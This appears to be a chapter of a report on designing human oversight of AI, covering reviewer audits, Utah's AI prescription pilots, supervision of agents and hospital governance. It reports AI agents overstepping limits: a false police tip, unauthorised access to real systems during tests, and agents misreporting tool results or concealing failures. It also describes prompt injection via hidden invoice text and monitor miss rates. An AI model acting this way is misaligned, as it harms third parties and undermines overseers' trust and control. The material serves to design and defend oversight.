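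The most serious risk is that a seeded error reaches a real person. An airport screener who misses a fake gun image does no harm because the gun was never in the bag, but a referee who misses a seeded false refusal could leave a claimant unable to pay her rent. The office should therefore build seeded cases from invented or closed files, and its software should block them from being sent whatever the referee decides, because a reminder to remove them by hand is not enough. If the office instead alters the draft in a live case, the referee must afterwards review the real draft from the beginning, just as the screener looks at the bag again.

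Referees should know that the office seeds errors, but not which errors are seeded. Screeners at the European airport knew about their tests. Keeping the tests secret probably wouldn't help, since the first referee to hear about one would tell the others, and they might then suspect that every odd case was a test.

### Reading override rates with other measures

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is usually the easiest measure to collect, but it is nearly meaningless on its own. For example, two offices might each handle 1,000 drafts a month and override 2% of them.

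| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Typical review time | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Seeded errors caught, of 50 | 45 | 8 |
| Wrong drafts that the audit implies | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that go out | 2 | About 85 |
| Complaints upheld | 0 or 1 | About 10 |

Office A has a good tool and attentive reviewers, who catch 18 of the tool's 20 errors and wrongly reject two correct drafts. Office B has a poor tool, and its reviewers catch about 15 of the tool's 100 errors. A director who saw only the override rate would think the two offices were equally good.

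A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. The tool may have become worse, or reviewers may be rejecting whatever they would have written differently. The seeded cases help to tell these apart, because in the second situation reviewers will also reject many drafts the office knows to be correct.

Office B's review time of 20 seconds would give it away, but Office A's six minutes would not prove that anyone was reading.

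Upheld complaints are the only measure in the table that comes from the people affected, and they can reveal errors the office did not think to seed. But they arrive months late, and most people who receive a wrong decision do not complain. If half of Office B's 85 errors are wrongful refusals and a quarter of those claimants appeal successfully, the office will see about ten upheld complaints, and none from the claimants it overpaid. Complaints may also fall because the appeal form has become harder to find.

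Of the four, the catch rate on seeded errors is the most informative, if the office reads it alongside the false alarm rate. The others are useful as warnings. For example, if the override rate halves in the week after an update, either the tool has improved or its new errors are harder to see. The office can find out which by seeding new errors and checking a larger random sample. It should not use any of these measures to set bonuses, because a referee whose pay depends on overrides will make unnecessary ones.

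### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Utah is publicly testing how quickly review can shrink. In a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027, an AI from Nolla Health, a New York company, issues first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not visited a doctor. It can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. The pilot's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The big chatbot companies' consumer terms try to limit such liability.

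A Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions reduces physician review in three stages, according to the company's description quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. Then, up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

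An older Utah pilot, in which a system called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, uses a different threshold. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. The table shows what reviewers could find with each number of reviews, if they recognise every serious error.

| Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing a serious error if the rate is 1% | The same if the rate is 0.1% | Upper bound if they see none |
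|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic, per drug class) | 92% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 99% | 39% | 0.6% |

The first 100 patients are therefore too few. If one prescription in 100 contained a serious error, there would still be a 37% chance that the AI would make none in the first stage. All 500 together are enough to detect a 1% rate, because even physicians who recognised only 70% of serious errors would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. However, the physicians may all miss the same errors if they see only what the AI saw, which was a face scan and the patient's answers to a questionnaire. Reviewing 500 patients also reveals little about a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 100 serious errors if the company treated 100,000 people.

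Finding an error is useful only if it changes what happens next. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. A system that made serious errors in 1% of cases could meet both targets. If a physician stops a dangerous prescription in the first stage, no patient is harmed, so the case counts as a disagreement but not as an adverse event, and the target allows five disagreements in every 100 cases. The agreement target is also easy to meet, since the company says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

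The state could fix this by grading disagreements by severity, so that a dangerous prescription counts more than a preference for a different cream. Something like this already happens in the Doctronic pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions, using a published risk framework, rated the incidents so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised concerns about the pilot in April 2026.

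In Nolla's third stage, how much the physicians can learn depends on how many prescriptions the AI issues. If it issues 1,000 a month and 1% contain a serious error, ten patients a month will receive a faulty prescription. A physician who reviews 10% of prescriptions will see one of those ten on average, and none in about a third of months. The extra reviews of side effects and escalations will add errors that patients notice, but are unlikely to add a patient whose rash was never acne and who stops using the cream without reporting a problem. If the AI issues only 100 prescriptions a month, the 10% sample contains ten cases, and reaching 300 would take two and a half years, which is longer than the pilot. The state could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of reviews each month, because a sample's precision depends mostly on the number of cases in it and very little on the percentage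 of the total it covers.

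## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or moving money, with little human direction. Many of these actions take effect before anyone has looked at them, unlike a draft ruling that a benefits office can hold until a referee has read it. The agent's supervisor has to decide in advance which actions should wait for a person to review them, and needs a way to notice mistakes in the rest.

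### One invoice, from the inbox to the bank

Suppose the warehouse company gives its accounts clerk an agent that pays suppliers. An email arrives with an €18,400 invoice from the company's pallet supplier and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The invoice is real, but the note comes from a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

| What happens | Where a person can intervene | Can the company undo it? |
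|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email and the invoice | Limit which mailboxes it can read | Nothing to undo |
| It matches the invoice to an order | Look at invoices without a match | Yes |
| It replaces the supplier's bank details | Phone the supplier on a number already on file | Yes, until the next payment |
| It schedules the payment | Approve or cancel the payment | Yes, until the bank sends the money |
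| The bank sends the money | Ask the bank to recall it | Often not |
| The agent emails the supplier to confirm | Read the email first | No, but the company can send a correction |

The clerk has the best chance of catching the problem when the agent changes the supplier's bank details. At the next step, the payment screen shows a genuine supplier, the right amount and a matching order, so she could study it carefully and find nothing wrong. If she had used a chatbot that only read invoices, she would have had to type in the new account number herself, and might have wondered about it.

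The agent may finish all this in under a minute while the clerk is doing something else. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will complete a six-step task without error 94% of the time, but a thirty-step task only 74%. The company can correct its own ledger afterwards, but it has no control over the fraudster's account. The clerk is also both user and supervisor, so she wants the invoice paid but is supposed to question whether it should be.

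### How supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents damage the human oversight their safety depends on. They consider this oversight necessary because agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every possible sequence of steps beforehand when agents are built to work without step-by-step instructions. Reviewing only the final output also misses errors, so someone has to follow the agent while it works.

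Supervising an AI agent falls almost entirely to its users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell them to review and double-check its work, but they get hardly any tools for this. They have to pursue their own goals, grant permissions, judge whether each step is correct and safe, and foresee its consequences. To do this well, they would have to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the information it passed to other software. All of this arrives faster than they can read it, and some of it may change or disappear. The agent's account may also be unreliable, since agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure.

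A person supervising an agent mostly sees a stream of requests for approval. After many of these, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. They tend to judge routine requests quickly and automatically, and do not easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. A request to change a supplier's bank details may look just like the forty harmless ones before it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers also took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

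Long use of AI agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. A clerk who no longer matches invoices herself, for example, gets less practice at questioning them. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer" and regard it as Bainbridge's irony applied to agents.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may count a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. If users are tired, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if no developer intends this.

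The evidence for these claims is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the claims about attention, but some of the evidence on agents is programmers' own accounts of their work. Studies of skill loss have had conflicting results, as the colonoscopy trials showed, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. The claim that users lack the means to supervise is the easiest to test, because a buyer can open a product and check whether it shows what a supervisor needs to know.

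### Three objections, and the remedies

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that the mental effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They add that agents' capabilities are growing faster than research on their users. These points show that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

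Improving the interface will not fix shifts that are too long, though some people think better explanations and richer logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with them, but point out that a tired person has to read the explanations too, and that a wrong explanation can anchor her judgement.

The most ambitious objection to supervision is that AI systems will become so well aligned with human intentions that they won't need it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations call for oversight now. Training on people's preferences can't replace oversight, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers, even when these make them less sceptical.

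They divide their remedies between developers, who build agents, and deployers. Developers should specify what an agent may do without approval, and let it finish a logical unit of work before presenting all the changes together. A clerk who approves ten payments one at a time can't compare them as she could in a single list, where a new bank account might stand out. Ordinary software should check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether an account number matches the one on file. Before a consequential step, the screen could prompt the clerk to state what she is assuming when she approves it.

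Deployers should choose supervisors who know the work and should not reward them for volume. They should not give the role to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, such as a clerk trying to empty her inbox. Many of the other proposed measures, such as breaks, rotation, practice without AI and planted errors, would suit any review work. A deployer can also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that the file is missing.

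Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching whether a supervisor stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in appraisals. They gathered their proposals from other fields and did not test them, so it is unclear how much each would help with agents. One proposal, recording one's own view before seeing the machine's, made no overall difference in the heart-sound trial.

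### What Anthropic and Google report

Company data give some idea of how people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

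Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That would support the view that people adapt. However, the company acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

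Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This is a useful form of supervision when the agent has reason to be unsure, but it would not help the clerk if the agent believed the fraudster's note.

The same study examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower.

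The 0.8% figure is a good argument for selective approval, because a supervisor who approved only the irreversible actions would see one action in 125. At present, many users see far more than that. The newsletter *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate does not prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely.

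Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but its conclusion agrees with what is known about approval fatigue. The conclusion applies less well outside programming, because code is unusually easy to test before release. When an agent makes significant decisions about people, a human still needs to consider each case, as the ICO's draft guidance requires for meaningful involvement.

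AI generates three quarters of new code at Google, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development "but humans remain involved". Involvement could mean typing one correction or rewriting half the code, so it does not show how well humans check the AI's work.

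### Deciding what the agent may do alone

The most dependable safeguard is to withhold permissions that the agent does not need. The invoice agent must read one mailbox and the order records to prepare payments, but it need not edit suppliers' bank details. Without that permission, it cannot carry out the fraudster's request, even if a tired clerk approves it. Accountants have long applied the same principle to employees by not letting the person who enters bank details also release payments.

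Narrow permissions also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as white text on a white invoice. A clerk checking the invoice cannot see the hidden text, so asking her to be vigilant would not help. The programmer Simon Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

For actions the agent needs to take, the company can ask for approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

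| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone and the system logs it | Reading invoices, matching them to orders, paying known accounts up to €5,000 |
| A person approves, unless an administrator has switched on automatic approval | Payments of €5,000 to €10,000 to known accounts |
| A person always approves | Payments above €10,000, first payments to any account, deletion of records, forms sent to a public authority |
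| The agent has no permission | Changing bank details, its own permissions or its log |

The third row is a list of actions that nobody can approve automatically. The list is needed because people switch on automatic approval as they gain experience, as Anthropic's data show. An administrator should control the list so a busy clerk cannot turn it off. It should also be short, because every added item produces more requests and brings back the fatigue.

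Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a month in six steps each. If it asked the clerk to approve every step, she would get 2,400 requests, which would take ten hours at 15 seconds each. If the rules reduce these to 40 requests, she can spend five minutes on each, enough time to phone a supplier, and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. But a large payment can be split to stay under a threshold. Four payments of €4,600 add up to the fraudster's €18,400, and each is below the €5,000 limit, so the company also needs a cap on what the agent can pay one account in a week.

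An approval step can let a reviewer change an action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human validation in Amazon's agent platform. One asks the user to confirm a proposed action. The other returns control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action runs. Returning control suits a first payment to a new account, because a clerk can enter the account number that the supplier gave by phone. The document also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

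Automated monitors can take over some of the routine approvals. By default, Claude Code requires approval for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes using a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to check each action for signs of danger, such as mass file deletion, before it runs. Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that in 11% of cases auto mode would not have prevented the action. A classifier doesn't tire, but it may miss the same kind of action every time. It is therefore a poor replacement for the clerk when an action is irreversible, though a reasonable check on actions the company can undo.

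### A false murder tip and 81 days

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about a case. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator.

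The website's spam filter, rather than human supervision of the agent, kept the tip from doing much harm. If the tip had reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough for the police to question someone or raise a family's hopes. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

Allowing the agent to read random web pages but not submit forms would have prevented the incident. Anthropic lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. According to a Korean summary of the report on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could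 confirm its security and monitoring measures. The summary adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have avoided some of the failures. But instructions alone are not enough, because users give agents vague tasks every day.

Detection time matters because an agent can repeat a mistake until someone notices. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 payments each working day, and an update causes it to send 1% of them to the wrong account. A weekly check would find the fault after about one wrong payment. If nobody noticed for 81 days (58 working days), the agent would make about twelve wrong payments, and the earliest would be the hardest to recover.

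To find such mistakes quickly, the company needs a log that a person can read. Each entry should record what the agent did, in which system, on what evidence and with whose approval. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, because the agent's summary may leave out a failure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw record.

Large deployments produce far more records than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. To look for further cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. One person working full-time would need more than 75 years to review the flagged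 transcripts at one minute each. The search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omitted transcripts only in August, while assembling material for an outside evaluator. Monitoring can only catch incidents in the logs it covers, so a deployer should keep a list of every agent it runs and where each one's logs go. It can also stage a harmless fault occasionally and measure how long the alert takes to reach a named person.

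### A stop that works

When a clerk notices that an agent handling payments has made a mistake, she has to be able to stop it. Closing the agent's window may not be enough, because payments may already be in the bank's queue and the agent may have started other agents. The stop control should withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox and the bank, cancel anything still queued, and record unfinished work. The clerk should be able to use it without asking a manager or having to justify a false alarm.

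The company should test the stop button before it needs it, using dummy payments and the staff who will be on duty, not the engineer who built it. If the agent makes a payment every ten seconds and its access takes two minutes to expire, twelve more payments will go out after the clerk presses the button. An untested stop button might be one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn about. The test should also cover the hours after the stop, because invoices will still fall due and someone has to know how to pay them by hand.

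### Naming a safety lead in a team of agents

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents. One might read invoices, a second match them to orders and a third schedule payments. Each could do its part as instructed while none checks whether the money is going to the right recipient.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in experiments with five Claude models. The experiments compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, and treating those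 27 alone would have cost an average of $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was at most about five points. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. A company therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or a team's results on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

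Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, discover that it harmed patients, or fix it after discovering the harm. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was weaker in the news task.

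Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. These two measures brought the teams to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task with every model. On the news task, they closed only part of the gap for one model. A safety lead without the specification also helped, but less consistently.

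These results come only from Claude models, and a single agent's choices are not necessarily safe. They still suggest that the warehouse company should make one agent responsible for the whole process from email to bank, with the power to hold a payment. That agent may also miss the fraud, so the company should name a person to receive its warnings and check some of the payments it lets through.

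## Building supervision into an organisation's governance

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check head scans for bleeding in the brain and move suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' queue. A radiologist reads every scan and can overrule the tool. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, whose images differ slightly from those the tool was trained on, and the tool begins to miss small bleeds in the new images. A radiologist who opens one of these scans sees the bleed and reports it, but the patient has already waited three hours because the tool put the scan at the bottom of the queue.

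Her correction does not undo the delay or change how the tool sorts the next scan. She is also unlikely to notice a pattern in the tool's misses. Suppose ten radiologists share 1,000 head scans a month, of which 100 show bleeding. The tool used to miss 5 of the 100. It now misses 6 of the 30 bleeds on the new scanner and 3 or 4 of the other 70, so each radiologist sees about one missed bleed a month instead of one every two months. Someone has to collect all ten radiologists' corrections and sort them by scanner to discover that the tool misses 20% of bleeds on one scanner and 5% on the others. That person also needs the power to restrict the tool, or direct access to someone who does.

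### Green's objection, and Laux's distrust

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green doubts that people can do what many oversight policies ask of them. He also argues that such policies make a flawed tool easier to defend. An agency can admit that its tool is often wrong but say that a person checks every result. If the tool then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

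Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification. The hospital could gather such evidence by running the tool silently for a few months, comparing its results with the radiologists' reports, and then testing the radiologists with planted errors.

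Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford and a co-author of Gaube's, starts from similar evidence in his 2024 article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Democracies do not assume that officials are competent and honest, so they limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions. Laux wants to treat the people who oversee AI the same way. His principles include justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions and transparency. In the hospital, permission to use the tool might expire after a year, and two people might have to agree before anyone switches it back on after a fault.

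Laux also distinguishes decisions that require a person from decisions that stand unless a person corrects them. The head-scan tool involves both. A radiologist must read the scan before any diagnosis goes out, but the order of the queue takes effect without anyone's approval. A hospital that tells patients "a radiologist checks every scan" is describing only the diagnosis.

One reply to Green is that his remedy would delay good tools. The Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it, so a hospital that waits for perfect evidence also harms patients. Another reply is that evidence gathered before use goes out of date, as it did here when the new scanner arrived. Both replies affect how much evidence to demand and how often to renew it, but neither justifies demanding no evidence. The requirement for public approval is harder to apply to a private company, because it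 has no legislature to ask.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich draws a different conclusion from people's weakness as overseers. In a talk, *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), he argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore reject an AI's advice when it would help them most. He proposes that decision makers commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. This could work where the AI is known to be better than the person, but radiologists who had committed to following the tool would have missed six bleeds a month on the new scanner. An institution needs the evidence Green asks for before it can safely make such a commitment.

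*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) raises a different objection, arguing that governance cannot rest on rules and audits alone and that schools and professional training should teach people to oversee AI. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, and better training would not have enabled any one radiologist to see the pattern across scanners.

### A task layer and an oversight layer

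Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that separates work from its supervision. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains whatever monitors the task layer and intervenes in it. This layer has its own goals, staff, technology and rules, any of which can also fail.

The oversight layer can be divided into three types. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases and changes the system, the task or the working arrangements. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Overseers at every level repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass a problem on, as when a radiologist reports a fault that only the developer can repair.

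To put this into practice, Gaube and colleagues wrote a documentation template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and a tool that reads head scans. For the head-scan tool, the task is to find bleeding and other urgent conditions quickly and accurately. The AI marks suspicious areas, gives a probability and reorders the queue. It may do badly when images are blurred, when the patient has had brain surgery, or when harmless calcium deposits look like blood. The radiologist, who works under time pressure with frequent interruptions, is free to ignore the AI and signs the report. The table summarises the rest of the example.

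| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect this patient | Find faults that no single case reveals | Enforce device law, professional standards and contracts |
| People | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | The AI's marks, the image, earlier scans, the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims |
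| How often | Every scan | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident or update | At set audits, and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override the AI, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke team | Retrain, restrict or suspend the tool, or change the working arrangements | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |
| How they can fail | Alert fatigue, or doubt about when to step in | Incomplete logs, or averages that hide serious errors | Late reports, or criteria too general for clinical work |

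Filling in the template can expose gaps. In the hiring example, it showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use the template and found it helpful, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it make fewer errors.

The head-scan example gives several groups the authority to suspend the tool, but a hospital would still have to decide who would act at night and how many missed bleeds would justify suspension.

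### From an inventory to the board

A template describes one tool, and a hospital may have dozens. The hospital should first list every use of AI, recording each tool's purpose, provider and version, the people it affects and where its logs go. Purchase records will not show every use. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report for financial firms by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns of "shadow AI", which employees use without permission. Providers also add AI features to software that an organisation already has. The hospital should ask its staff what they use, and make clear that it will not punish an honest answer.

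Each tool then needs an owner, a named person who answers for it and can stop it. For the head-scan tool, this should be the clinical lead for radiology rather than the head of IT, because she knows what a missed bleed does to a patient and controls how the radiologists work. She probably chose the tool and wants it to succeed, so other people have to check it as well.

A group that the owner does not control should approve the AI tool before anyone uses it. The group should ask Green's two questions and write down the conditions under which the answers hold, including which scanners the hospital tested. Otherwise, the people who buy the next scanner will not think of the AI tool. A low-risk tool needs much less. An inventory entry may be enough for one that drafts the canteen menu.

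Next, the organisation needs reviewers with the time, evidence and authority that their task requires. A risk function that does not report to the owner should then monitor the tool and the reviewers together. The FSB's draft similarly recommends that the staff who designed a system should not monitor it after launch. The risk function calculates the catch rate and the other measures of review quality, and has to understand the tool well enough to question the owner's explanations.

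People with the expertise to supervise AI are scarce. At roundtables in late 2025, financial firms told officials that cautious risk functions may delay AI projects, partly because they lack expertise (Bank of England, 2026). The firms disagreed about whether this much caution was necessary. A hospital that cannot hire an expert could share one with other hospitals.

Internal auditors check whether everyone else does what the procedures require. They might pick ten overrides from the past year and check whether anybody analysed each one. They should report to the board's audit committee and should not have helped choose the tool. Financial firms call the groups involved the three lines: those who run the system, those who monitor its risks, and the auditors.

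The board decides which uses to forbid and how much risk to accept. According to the FSB's draft, it should also receive the information it needs to judge whether its approach still works, including any past decision not to use AI. If the head-scan tool raises no false alarms, its overall accuracy falls only from 99.5% to about 99% after the new scanner arrives, but the share of bleeds it misses on that scanner rises from 5% to 20%. A board that sees only the accuracy figure will think almost nothing has happened. It should see missed bleeds by scanner, the delays they caused, suspensions, upheld complaints, and overdue repairs.

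A clinic with five employees can't have all these departments. The owner may also be the reviewer, but someone outside the clinic should examine the records once a year.

### Who may switch the tool off

The hospital should settle who can suspend the tool before anything goes wrong. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Who | Trigger | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | She distrusts the result for one scan | Ignore it and move the scan up the queue |
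| Senior radiologist on duty | Two missed bleeds in one shift, or the tool stops working | Switch off the sorting immediately |
| Owner | Five missed bleeds in a month on one scanner | Suspend the tool for that scanner |
| Head of risk | The owner does not act within a day, or the fault affects several scanners | Suspend the tool throughout the hospital |
| Regulator | Serious harm, or use outside the approved purpose | Restrict or withdraw the tool |

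The owner's threshold of five missed bleeds a month is a compromise. With 30 bleeds a month on a scanner, a tool that misses 5% of them will miss five or more by chance in about one month in 64, so the hospital would suspend a sound tool about once every five years per scanner. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the tool will reach the threshold in about three months out of four. With a threshold of four, the hospital would detect the fault in seven months out of eight, but would suspend a sound tool about every 16 months.

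The tool still moves most bleeds to the top of the queue, so the hospital needs a substitute for when the tool is suspended, such as having the referring doctor mark urgent scans. Staff should practise using the substitute. Nobody should need permission to suspend the tool. Restarting it should require a test on images from the affected scanner, then signatures from both the owner and the head of risk.

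### Records, complaints and appeals

For each scan, the hospital should record the tool's version, the scanner, the AI's result, the radiologist's decision, and the times of the result and decision. When the radiologist disagrees with the tool, she should be able to record the reason with one click. The hospital should also record every approval, update and suspension, with the name of the person responsible. The FSB's draft recommends analysing overrides for patterns and using them to improve both the AI and the oversight. Since these are medical records, risk staff should see scan numbers rather than patients' names where possible.

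When a patient whose bleed went unread for three hours complains about the wait, she is unlikely to mention AI, because she does not know that a tool sorted the queue. The complaints office should look up her scan in the tool's log. If the tool misplaced it, the office should tell her so and send the case to the owner and the risk function, who can add it to the monthly figures and use the scan to test the next version. When the hospital finds a fault itself, it should also look for patients who were delayed but never complained.

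The FSB's draft counts the chance to appeal against an AI output, which it calls "contestability", as a form of human oversight. In one of its examples, a customer suspects that bias led to a loan being refused. The person who hears the appeal can correct that decision, but if nobody tells the tool's owner, the next applicant may get the same wrong answer. The organisation should therefore record every successful appeal in the same log as the reviewers' overrides.

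### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and M-25-21

Organisations often build such a structure around a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office, sets rules for how US federal agencies manage AI, with stricter rules for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or safety, even if a person oversees that decision.

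| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2023 | 1.0, from 2023 | April 2025 |
| Who follows it | Organisations that choose to | Organisations that choose to | US federal agencies |
| Human oversight | Its guidance includes reviewers with authority to override the AI | Define, assess and document how people oversee the system | Provide suitable oversight, intervention and accountability, and train operators |
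| Stopping a system | The organisation sets its own procedure | Assign responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves | Stop a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices |
| Complaints | Let outsiders report harm | Let users and affected people report problems and appeal | Offer timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate |

M-25-21 is the strictest of the three because an agency must stop any high-impact use of AI that doesn't meet the requirements, although the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. NIST's framework is the most useful for designing oversight because it includes assessing the oversight process itself. None of them specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

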